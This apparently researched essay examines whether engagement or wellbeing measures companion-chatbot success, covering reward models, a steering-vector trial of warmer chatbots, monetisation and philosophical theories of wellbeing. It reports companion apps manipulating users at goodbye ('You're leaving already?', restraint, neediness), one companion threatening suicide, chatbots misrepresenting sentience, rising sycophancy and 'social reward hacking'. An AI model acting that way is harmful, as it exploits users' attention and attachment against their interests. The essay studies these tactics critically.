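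Meta could catch this because it checked the reward model against actual engagement. But a version that raises engagement without benefiting users would pass that check, much as the flattering GPT-4o passed OpenAI's A/B test. A seven-day test is also much shorter than the months over which Zhou and colleagues expected gimmicks to fail.

### From use to success

Irvine and colleagues base their metrics on the assumption that users who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. That seems true, but a developer who reads the metric has to reason in the opposite direction, from longer conversations to captivated users. People may talk for longer because they enjoy the chatbot, but also because they are bored or anxious. Economists call it revealed preference when they infer what people want from what they choose, and the argument for engagement can be set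 out in the same terms:

1. People return to what they value.
2. How much they use a chatbot therefore shows how much they value it.
3. A social chatbot succeeds by giving people something they value.
4. So more use means more success.

There are good reasons to measure success by engagement. Adults can decide for themselves how to spend their evenings, and researchers need a good reason to overrule them. Entertainment is also a benefit. People don't expect a detective novel to make them less lonely, and a reader who stays up to finish one has usually enjoyed it.

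What users do, such as whether they come back, can also be more informative than what they say. See and colleagues found that a chatbot's constant questions put people off even though few complained about them. On Chai, 84% of rated replies received the maximum four stars, so the ratings do little to distinguish good replies from excellent ones. When Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict four-star ratings, conversations did not become measurably longer.

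But people also return to things out of habit. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) provides some evidence that companion chatbots are not especially habit-forming for most people who try them. Researchers assigned people to use either a companion chatbot or word games every day for 21 days. Afterwards, 14 people carried on with the chatbot and 40 with the games. Four weeks later, 6 were still using the chatbot and 26 were still playing the games. However, these participants hadn't sought out a companion chatbot, and people who do may respond differently.

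The study also illustrates a deeper problem with using continued use as a measure. The researchers took it to measure habit, while Irvine and colleagues took it to measure how engaging a chatbot is. The word games may have been more addictive or more fun, and usage figures alone can't distinguish the two. Later research on liking and wanting tries to separate them.

Use is also weak evidence of value because a choice only shows what someone prefers among the options she has. Suppose a woman talks to her companion chatbot for twenty minutes a day, then for two hours a day after her closest friend moves abroad. The chatbot hasn't improved, and she would still rather see her friend. It may be doing her a lot of good in the circumstances, but the extra hundred minutes reflect the loss of her friend's company at least as much as what the chatbot provides. Use can also rise because someone is getting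 worse. One of XiaoIce's most popular features was a 33-day programme of comfort for users who seemed extremely unhappy, and its usage would grow if more users became miserable.

The most serious objection is that a chatbot can change the options its users choose from. If it tells a lonely user that her friends don't really understand her, and she stops seeing them, she has more free evenings to spend with it. Each evening she sensibly chooses the chatbot over being alone, and engagement goes up. The company can't defend this by saying it respects her choices, because its product has made her alternatives worse.

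A chatbot trained to maximise engagement could learn to declare love without its developer intending it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied logs from a group that included some very heavy users, with tens of thousands of messages over a few months. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience also predicted longer conversations. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely to flirt. But a reward model trained to predict whether users keep talking learns from correlations, so it could well favour declarations of love.

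Zhou and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They ask whether users should stay in control if talking only to XiaoIce harms them in the long run, and they warn that its "perfect" personality could lead to addiction. They answer that users should be in control unless XiaoIce detects possible harm, in which case it may make them take a break or suggest bed at two in the morning. This policy is sensible, but it relies on a standard other than engagement to decide when engagement is excessive.

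Engagement supports only modest conclusions about a companion app's success. If hardly anyone opens the app a second time, it is probably not a very good companion. Heavy use, such as two hours a day, shows that the app affects people, but the developer needs other evidence to find out whether it helps or harms them.

### How companies earn money from use

Companies have financial reasons to prefer engagement as a measure of success, but how strong those reasons are depends on how users pay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) lists subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising as the main sources of income for the companion apps it studied.

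A company that charges a flat subscription benefits when a user renews but pays for every extra message. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and each reply costs a tenth of a cent to generate. At 3,000 replies a month the company has $7 left, and at 12,000 it loses $2. Such a company should care much more about retention than about turns per session. It may still want free users to chat a lot, since someone who keeps reaching a daily limit of 70 messages has a reason to subscribe. Chai AI (2026) puts its annual recurring revenue at $100 million.

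Character.AI shows that an engaged audience doesn't guarantee a viable business. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. In court papers quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it described its user base as "large and engaged" but said it had failed to generate enough cash because of high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and dealings with regulators. CBS News reported that families had sued the company, alleging that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs for companion apps rise with every conversation. While looking for a buyer, the company still named a "safe and engaging experience" as a top priority in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

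When an app charges for individual items, extra use can bring in extra money. *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes Maoxiang, a companion app from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Users can subscribe for 25 yuan a month (about $3.50), buy a virtual currency called "cat food", and pay to unlock chapters of a story. One user spent nearly 1,000 yuan in three months. In the first quarter of 2026, Maoxiang earned more than any other generative AI app on Apple's Chinese store. It typically had one to two million monthly users, while ByteDance's general assistant, Doubao, had more than 200 million daily users.

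According to Huxiu's *月入300万美金的“AI版模拟人生”，抢了AI社交产品的饭碗？* (2026), users of Enjoy-AI Town, a life-simulation app with AI characters, buy coins for food and gifts that count towards their intimacy with a character, and a subscription makes the relationship advance faster. The company earns more from a user who badly wants a character's affection than from one who is content with an occasional chat, which gives it a reason to make affection feel scarce. A developer could still defend this as a game, and many players no doubt enjoy it as one.

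The app took in about $3 million in the thirty days to 28 November 2026, nearly five times as much as in the previous thirty. Its characters still mixed up their memories, repeated themselves and acted out of character, all of which human raters would mark down. With revenue growing that fast, the company has little financial pressure to fix these faults.

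## Evidence that people can want more of a chatbot without gaining from it

Usage figures can't show whether someone who opens a companion app every evening enjoys it or finds it hard not to. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to have it again. The two usually go together, as when people who enjoy a restaurant want to go back. But a long-term smoker may crave cigarettes more than he used to and enjoy them less. If chatbots can have a similar effect, people may keep coming back to one that they enjoy less and that does them no good.

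Kirk and colleagues designed their month-long trial to test whether people can want more of a chatbot without gaining from it. Other researchers studied what happens when a user tries to leave, which shows more directly how a chatbot can increase use without increasing enjoyment.

### How a steering vector works

Kirk and colleagues needed versions of one chatbot that differed in relationship-seeking behaviour and in as little else as possible. Users could undo this difference if it were set only by written instructions. When the researchers simulated users who asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to change its style, for instance to act more like a tool, models that relied on instructions shifted about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking.

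They used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector, v, is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running:

new activations = original activations + λ × v

The number λ sets the strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, a positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it less so.

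The researchers found v using almost 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They then applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. Requests for a different style moved the scores by less than a quarter of a point, even when v was applied at high strengths.

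In a check with 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased, and remained about as coherent. Its results on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed within the range used in the trials (−1 to 1). But sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Although the trials used a narrower range, people with a warmer chatbot probably also had a more agreeable one, so some of the apparent effects of warmth may be effects of agreement.

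### The two trials

Of the 2,028 UK adults who enrolled in the main trial, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Each person talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, 20 conversations in all. The researchers randomly assigned three things:

- the strength of relationship-seeking, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1
- the topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy
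- memory, meaning whether the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations

This makes 20 combinations with about 100 people in each. Crossing the conditions let the researchers use every participant in all three comparisons and check whether warmth had a different effect in emotional conversations.

A second trial tested whether a single conversation is enough to produce an effect, by giving 1,506 people one conversation and surveying them again about a month later. The researchers recruited participants for both trials from the same pool but didn't randomly assign them to a trial, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within each one.

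After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. Every Friday they also answered questions about attachment. The main one measured separation distress by how strongly they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over.

The main results compare the two warmer versions (λ above 0) with the two cooler ones (λ below 0). The researchers had made the cooler versions colder than an ordinary chatbot, so the differences between the warmer versions and an ordinary chatbot may be smaller.

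### The appeal of warmth fades

After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones. By the twentieth, at the end of the month, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points per session as people got used to them, while ratings of the cooler ones rose by 0.19 as people came to like them. Selective dropout doesn't explain the change, since 91% of participants stayed to the end and people were no more likely to leave one group than another.

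Participants found the warmer chatbot better company but rated it practically the same as the other for helpfulness. The difference was 0.2 points and didn't change reliably over the month.

Because the gap shrinks over time, first-session ratings can mislead a developer. Suppose she can make only one of two improvements. A warmer personality raises engagingness by 11 points at first, but the gain shrinks by 0.36 points per session, as in the trial. Better advice raises it by a steady 8 points. If she asks users to rate their first conversation, the warmer personality will score 3 points higher. From the tenth session onwards, better advice gives the larger gain, and by the twentieth its gain is 8 points, compared with about 4 for the warmer personality.

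A reward model trained on first-session ratings would learn the same mistake, and one trained on the usual comparisons of single replies would be even more likely to. In the trial, the warmer versions were ahead at first and still slightly ahead after a month, but their initial advantage was almost three times as large as the later one.

People found the chatbot most engaging when its warmth was moderate (λ = 0.5), and less engaging at λ = 1. Attachment and the wish for AI company in future also peaked at λ = 0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel at a robot that looks almost human. They suggest that people won't accept claims of strong emotion or lived experience from a machine.

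Ordinary chatbots have been moving towards that moderate dose. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 behaved like their own model at λ = 0.28. They suggest that training on short-term preferences may be responsible. That would fit the trial's results, but they didn't test it, and companies may also have made their models warmer on purpose.

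### More attachment, no better wellbeing

The warmer chatbot produced more attachment even though its appeal was fading. Averaged over the month, people scored 6 points higher on separation distress and 10 points higher on feeling understood with the warmer chatbot than with the cooler versions. At the end, they also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. The second trial found no such effect a month after a single conversation.

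Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week in every group during the month, and slightly faster with the warmer versions. As the month went on, people with a warm chatbot, on average, found it less engaging, felt less understood, and felt sadder when the week's conversations ended.

The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't depend on self-reports, so at the end of the study they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% said goodbye anyway, and the odds were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. On average, people with warmer versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye, partly because many people with the coldest version also did. The goodbyes are therefore better evidence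 that repeated contact creates attachment than that warmth does.

None of this came with a measurable gain in wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined their questionnaires into two scores, one for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and one for social health (loneliness and social connection). Warmer and cooler versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.04 for social health. The margins of error were about 0.05 and 0.06, so the trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

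People who discussed their feelings every day unexpectedly ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. Talking about feelings may have taken the place of something more beneficial without doing harm, but this interpretation depends on the comparison between the two trials, which is weaker evidence.

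Memory had little effect on appeal or wellbeing, although Sterken and Kirkpatrick consider it especially important for a companion. It may have made little difference because the warmer versions seemed to remember people even without it. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for remembering earlier conversations.

A month with the warmer chatbot also changed what people believed. They rated it 14 points higher on a scale from tool to friend. Their belief that AI actually has consciousness or feelings was 5 points higher, although most still thought it has neither. This weakens the defence that a chatbot's claims of feeling are harmless fiction, because some users' beliefs may change over time.

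Averages can hide individual differences, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but became less sad at endings. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that this pattern would appear in one extra person for every 23 given a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, or for every 11 if the warm chatbot also discussed feelings and the cool one discussed policy.

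However, the 23% is not a rate of dependence, because the classification used only the direction of change. It would include someone whose enjoyment fell from 70 to 69 while her sadness rose from 20 to 22. The extra cases are more informative, because random assignment means the chatbot versions probably caused them.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial used the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so the researchers couldn't see whether people who wanted more of it would have used it more. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues measured extra use directly in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They focused on goodbyes because a goodbye is a clear sign that the user wants to stop. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 12% and 23% of conversations included a goodbye, and goodbyes were more common in longer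 conversations.

The researchers first tested six apps, 200 times each. In each test, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers classified the replies to that last message. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental wellness, used no manipulative tactics.

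These figures come from newcomers' short conversations with the apps, and may not hold for people who have used them for several months. They also are not evidence that anyone designed the replies to keep people talking. A reply in which a character grabs the user's arm might come from the romantic fiction in a model's training data. Chai's developers had openly trained it to prolong conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps.

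To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies that used this tactic | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
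|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Something to miss: "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |

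(A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3% of the apps' manipulative replies, and the experiment left it out. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.)

The researchers' main finding is that manipulative farewells increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. That ratio is large because people who got a plain farewell sent almost nothing. The most effective reply added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half. The participants also hadn't decided to leave, since the experiment told them to say goodbye after 15 minutes. People who need to be somewhere else might be harder to delay.

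### Why people stayed

More enjoyment didn't explain the extra activity. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the promise of "one more thing" with a plain farewell. After a 15-minute chat, those who got the promise were about 15 points more curious on a 100-point scale, but expected no more enjoyment from continuing (57 points against 58). The promise worked just as well after a five-minute chat.

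Other tactics worked partly by making people angry, so that they wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had continued after a manipulative reply. In 75% of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. Some offered to come back later, even after Jessie had claimed to be holding them by the arm. All these messages count as success if success is measured by engagement.

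The researchers found no sign that guilt kept people talking. De Freitas (2026) later argued, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, that needy farewells exploit the urge to look after someone in distress. In his account, a user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need her. The experiment gives this theory little support, since the needy reply was the least effective of the five. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and few people feel responsible for a stranger that quickly. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached, though no experiment has tested this yet.

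Interviews suggest that established users encounter pressure to stay. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study can't show how common this is because it had so few participants, recruited largely through online communities.

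In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average out of 100 was 46 for a plain farewell, 43 for "one more thing", 70 for the needy reply and 74 for restraint. People found "one more thing" more manipulative than the plain farewell, but apparently they didn't mind it enough to leave. Zhou and colleagues expected irritating tricks to drive users away in the long run. That may be true of the clumsy ones, but "one more thing", which prolonged conversations most, seems to carry little risk for the company.

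### Attachment, addiction or neither

It is normal to be sad when something pleasant ends, such as a holiday, and the sadness doesn't mean that people would have been better off without it. Distress at separation is also one of four signs by which psychologists recognise attachment, along with staying close to someone, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough confidence from them to go out and do other things. De Freitas argues that people show all four with AI companions, and that attachment can be good for them. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. In one of the studies De Freitas describes, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology but less than a pet, and few people would call grief for a pet a disorder.

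Kirk and colleagues accept that excitement can fade in a healthy relationship while attachment grows, but argue that such relationships also bring benefits, whereas their participants felt less understood as the weeks went by and were no better off at the end. They also found that the increase in sadness came mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot and ordinary sadness would be expected. Separation distress is therefore poor evidence of either harm or benefit, and gives little support to a company that treats users' attachment as proof of success.

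The effects were also small. Few people would notice a difference of 6 points out of 100 in their own feelings. But the participants were members of the public who had not chosen their chatbot and talked to it for no more than ten minutes a day. Someone who spends hours a day with a companion she designed herself might become much more attached. She might also benefit more, especially if she is lonely, but the trial can't show whether either would happen.

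Claims that people become addicted to chatbots go further than the evidence. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of chatbots and social robots by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They used strict definitions, under which problematic use meant losing control, letting the habit crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. They concluded that the studies demonstrated neither true attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. The review was not exhaustive, and the reviewers had to reconstruct their selection of studies because the original search records no longer existed. Nor do the 12 studies prove that nobody becomes addicted.

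The reviewers and De Freitas disagree partly about how much evidence is enough. De Freitas counts behaviour that resembles a sign of attachment, such as keeping Replika open at work, while the reviewers ask whether a study measured attachment as psychologists define it. Another sign of attachment is that companions give people the confidence to do other things, but even De Freitas considers the evidence for this tentative. That sign matters most for users' wellbeing because it concerns the rest of their lives.

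Some people describe their own chatbot use as an addiction. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries about this in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the signs included anxiety when trying to quit and damage to work, studies or relationships, and one person described chest pain when not chatting. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* points out that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis. Posts by people with a problem also can't show how common it is. But severe cases could be so rare that they barely affect the averages in a trial of the general public.

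Kirk and colleagues are more cautious than some accounts of their work. The published summary of Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk by a member of the research team's institute, refers to "addiction-like patterns". In the paper itself, Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement may be a better description, meaning that heavy use takes time from healthier activities.

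### What this means for engagement as a proxy

The case for engagement rested on the assumption that people return to what they value, so more use means more success. The farewell experiments are a clear counterexample, because one sentence from the chatbot increased use without changing expected enjoyment. Kirk and colleagues' trial casts doubt on a different assumption, that people who want a chatbot benefit from it. The trial didn't measure how much people would use the chatbot if left to themselves, and the farewell experiments didn't measure wellbeing, so neither shows a design choice leading to heavier use that brings no benefit. They also don't show that most use is of this kind. But they do show that a company can't treat a rise in engagement as evidence that its users are better off.

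The woman who couldn't sleep and said goodnight after four turns shows how large the error could be. Going by the experiment, she will send another 0.23 messages on average if the chatbot answers with a plain farewell, and 3.6 if it says there is one more thing. The second reply lengthens her conversation from about 4.2 turns to 7.6, an increase of 80%, and keeps her awake longer. The average over all users would rise much less, since most conversations end without a goodbye, but the second version would still score higher in an A/B test.

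Developers who want to keep using engagement as a measure can make it less misleading. They can stop counting engagement after a user first says goodbye, so that delaying people doesn't raise the chatbot's score. They can also give more weight to ratings from the twentieth conversation than from the first, and check whether people who are using the chatbot more are also enjoying it more. These changes would remove some of the worst incentives, but a user could still enjoy every conversation, leave whenever she liked and be no less lonely a year later.

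## Wellbeing as the measure of success: meanings, scales and the charge of paternalism

A developer who has removed every trick for prolonging conversations still has to decide what the chatbot should do for its users. A common answer is that it should improve their wellbeing, meaning how well their lives go for them. Few people would object to this goal, partly because it doesn't specify what makes a life go well.

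A hypothetical 71-year-old widower talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a day. He says he is happier than he has been since his wife died. He also sees his friends less, has dropped out of a weekly card game, and often doesn't answer the phone. Whether the chatbot has improved his life depends both on the facts and on what wellbeing is.

### Pleasure, desires and a list of goods

Philosophers usually divide theories of wellbeing into three kinds, as the philosopher Derek Parfit did in 1984. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. Pleasure here includes every enjoyable feeling, even quiet contentment. If the widower's report is accurate, a hedonist would say he is better off, and would count the missed card games only as lost enjoyment. But the hedonist also has to consider the rest of the widower's day and the years to come.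 Pleasant evenings now might lead to an unhappy old age if his friends stop ringing.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what he wants, and feeling that he has isn't enough. If the widower wants a friendly voice in the house and had come to find the card game a chore, the chatbot gives him what he wants. He may instead want someone to care whether he gets up in the morning. Assuming the chatbot can't care about him, that desire remains unmet, however comforted he feels.

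Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Their lists typically include friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. On this view, the widower loses something when he loses touch with his friends, even if he doesn't miss them. His greater happiness might still outweigh the loss. The obvious difficulty is who gets to write the list. Whoever writes it also has to decide whether a chatbot can be a friend, and most accounts of friendship require each friend to care about the other.

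### The experience machine

In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a test of hedonism. He described a machine that could give you any experience you like. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, while it seemed to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you wouldn't know you were in the machine. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not only to feel as if they are doing them. If they are right to refuse, there is more to wellbeing than pleasure.

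The widower's situation is much less extreme, since he knows he is talking to a chatbot and spends most of the day doing other things. A closer comparison would be two widowers who exchange identical messages every evening with someone called Anna. One man's Anna is a retired teacher who looks forward to hearing from him, while the other's is a chatbot whose developer has hidden this from him. If he never finds out, the two men's evenings feel the same, and a hedonist has to say they are equally well off. Most people would probably rather be the man writing to the teacher.

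The experience machine is less decisive than it first appears, because some of the reluctance to plug in may be reluctance to change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard published a reversed version, in which people imagined that they were already in the machine and could leave it for their real lives. Roughly half chose to stay when they knew nothing about those lives. Still, many people evidently care about more than how their lives feel, and a study that records only users' moods will miss those other concerns.

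### How studies measure wellbeing

Researchers seldom say which theory of wellbeing they accept, but each of their usual measures fits some theories better than others. Mood scales are closest to hedonism. Ratings of life satisfaction are closer to desire theories, because people judge their lives by their own standards. Counts of friends, or of hours spent with them, make most sense on the view that human company is good for people.

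The best-known measure of loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, from the University of California, Los Angeles. The full version has 20 questions, which people answer from 1 (never) to 4 (always), giving a total from 20 to 80. Some questions are positive, such as how often the person feels there are people to talk to. Researchers reverse the scores for these questions so that a higher total means more loneliness. Many studies use a version with only three questions.

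The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five positive statements about the past two weeks. People rate each from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and researchers multiply the total by 4 to get a score out of 100. The Satisfaction With Life Scale also has five statements, but about life as a whole. To measure social contact, researchers can use the Lubben Social Network Scale, which counts relatives and friends, or ask people to keep a diary of how they spend their time.

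The table gives invented scores for the widower before he started using the chatbot and six months later.

| Measure | Sample item | Scoring | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, three questions | How often do you feel that you lack companionship? | 1–3 each, total 3–9, higher is lonelier | 8 | 5 |
| WHO-5 | I have felt cheerful and in good spirits | 0–5 each, total × 4, range 0–100 | 36 | 56 |
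| Satisfaction With Life | In most ways my life is close to my ideal | 1–7 each, total 5–35 | 17 | 18 |
| Lubben, six questions | How many friends do you see or hear from at least once a month? | 0–5 each, total 0–30 | 14 | 10 |
| Time diary | Hours spent with other people | Hours a week | 12 | 5 |

The widower's WHO-5 score has risen above 50, and a score of 50 or less is a common reason to check someone for depression. But his Lubben score has fallen below 12, a common sign that someone is at risk of isolation. A study would count him as a success if it used only the WHO-5 and as a failure if it used only the Lubben scale.

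### Why two scales can move in opposite directions

Psychologists usually define loneliness as the gap between the relationships a person has and those they want. The gap can close because the person has gained company or because they have stopped wanting it. A widower's loneliness score could therefore fall while he sees fewer people, even if his loneliness and social contact are both measured accurately.

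The wording of loneliness questions also affects the results. A user who counts a chatbot as companionship but not as "people" will seem less lonely on the question about lacking companionship, but not on the question about having people to talk to. These questions predate companion chatbots, so researchers should tell participants whether to count the chatbot, or ask both ways.

Scales also differ in how much of life they cover. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 people who used AI for social purposes and sorted them into five groups, mainly by how close they felt to it. The groups' average ratings of how far talking to the AI made them feel close and cared for ranged from 2.7 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in those feelings but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The stronger association is unsurprising,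 because people who feel close to a chatbot are likely to say it makes them feel cared for. A developer who measured only this feeling could easily overestimate what the chatbot does for users' social lives overall.

Even when scales cover all of life, their scores can change at different speeds. Three pleasant evenings a week may soon raise the widower's wellbeing score for the past fortnight, but they will probably do less for his rating of his life as a whole, which also reflects his wife's death.

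### What 132 studies measured

Gong, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, reviewed 132 studies found by searching three databases in mid-2024. Of these, 126 used questionnaires and 43 used interviews. The reviewers sorted the measures by whether they concerned the chatbot, the user's experience of it, or changes in the user.

Studies of changes in users concentrated on distress. The review's table of measures cites 45 works for reductions in problems such as depression, anxiety and stress, but only 14 for overall wellbeing and 5 for social relationships. This focus is reasonable for a chatbot that offers exercises for anxiety, but it would be a serious gap in the evaluation of a companion chatbot, because the widower's friendships are where the harm might occur.

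Most of the studies were also small. Of the 126 that used questionnaires, 87 had fewer than 100 participants and only 4 had more than 1,000. Just 19 papers specified how long people used the chatbot, most often two to four weeks, though a few studies ran for six months. Two weeks is long enough to detect a better mood, but probably too short to detect whether users lose touch with their friends.

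Gong and colleagues found 109 standard scales in use, most of them from the United States or Europe and few adapted for other cultures. Someone who lives with three generations of family might answer a question about friends very differently from someone who lives alone, without being any worse off. Automated scores don't solve these problems, since the reviewers found only weak links between such scores and users' wellbeing.

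### Present and future selves

Even with perfect scales, a developer would still have to decide when to measure. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025), an essay that appeared before the month-long trial of warmer and cooler chatbots, argues that a relationship with a chatbot can change the goals by which the user judges it. Alignment means making an AI system act according to human goals or values. Developers usually treat those goals as fixed and as coming from outside the interaction. But the widower may want different things after a year with his companion, partly because of what it has said to him.

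The essay therefore calls for *socioaffective alignment*, which takes into account how the user and the AI influence each other. One way this can fail is what the essay calls social reward hacking. In an older example from AI safety, a robot rewarded for cleaning learns to knock over vases so that it has more to clean. A chatbot rewarded for long conversations could use social cues to make users need more conversation, at the expense of their long-term wellbeing. This can happen without anyone intending it, which makes it harder to notice.

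Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within a person. A user's present wishes may conflict with his future interests. His choices may stop being his own as the chatbot shapes his preferences. And a good relationship with a chatbot may weaken his relationships with people. They link these conflicts to competence, autonomy and relatedness, which some psychologists regard as basic needs.

A calculation shows why measurement can't resolve the conflict between present and future by itself. Suppose the chatbot makes the widower 2 points better off in each of the first 6 months, compared with life without it, and 1 point worse off in each of the next 18, because he has lost touch with his friends. If every month counts equally, he loses overall:

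6 × 2 − 18 × 1 = −6

If each month counts for 10% less than the month before, the early gains are worth about 9.4 points and the later losses about 4.5, for a net gain of almost 5 points. Two researchers with the same data could disagree about whether the chatbot helped him. A four-week study would find only the early gains.

Some psychologists distinguish pleasure from meaning, and the essay suggests that a chatbot might sometimes accept short-term discomfort for the sake of long-term growth. It could encourage the widower to go to the card game when he would rather stay in and talk. The essay proposes doing this with information and sound arguments, if he wants that kind of help. If he didn't want it, the chatbot would be managing his life according to someone else's idea of growth.

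### The case against paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for their own good and against their wishes. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others, partly because each person cares and knows more about their own wellbeing than anyone else does.

Suppose a developer notices that the widower is spending less time with people and limits him to an hour a day. He could reply that he is of sound mind and isn't harming anyone, and that nobody limits how long a man may read, pray or sit with his dog. His friends are tired of hearing about his wife, but he can tell the chatbot the same story every night. Researchers count his hours with other people because they assume those hours are good for him, but he could answer that after seventy years of being around people, he knows which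 hours he enjoys.

Interviews with users suggest that standard scales miss things they value. Manoli and colleagues found that heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika valued constant availability and inexhaustible tolerance, which no human friend can offer. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports on 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI. One woman said she hid her depression from friends because they preferred her cheerful. She could be honest with Claude, and said she had become better at taking her medication. A man with autism used his companion to calm himself between therapy sessions. Another woman called her relationship a "trial run" that gave her the confidence to make friends at college. Counting users' friends might eventually capture this last benefit, but it would miss the other two.

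The interviews also suggest that well-meant safeguards can hurt people. One man said it felt "really bad" when his companion reminded him that it was an AI. A woman's companion told her for several days that she should love someone in the real world. She felt rejected, but kept asking until it agreed to be her partner.

However, the same participants provide some of the best evidence against leaving everything to the user's choice in the moment. One woman skipped classes to talk to her companion. Another said trying to live without hers felt "like taking drugs". Seven of the 16 had broken up with a companion, and five of the seven had gone back. One participant, who had put her phone in a drawer so she could study, said she would have liked some help managing her use. Giving her that help would not have been paternalistic, because she wanted it.

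Testimony about benefits also needs checking. One man said his companion had eased his anxiety so much that he had stopped his medication and therapy. He considered this a success and may be right, but a doctor would want to know how he was a year later.

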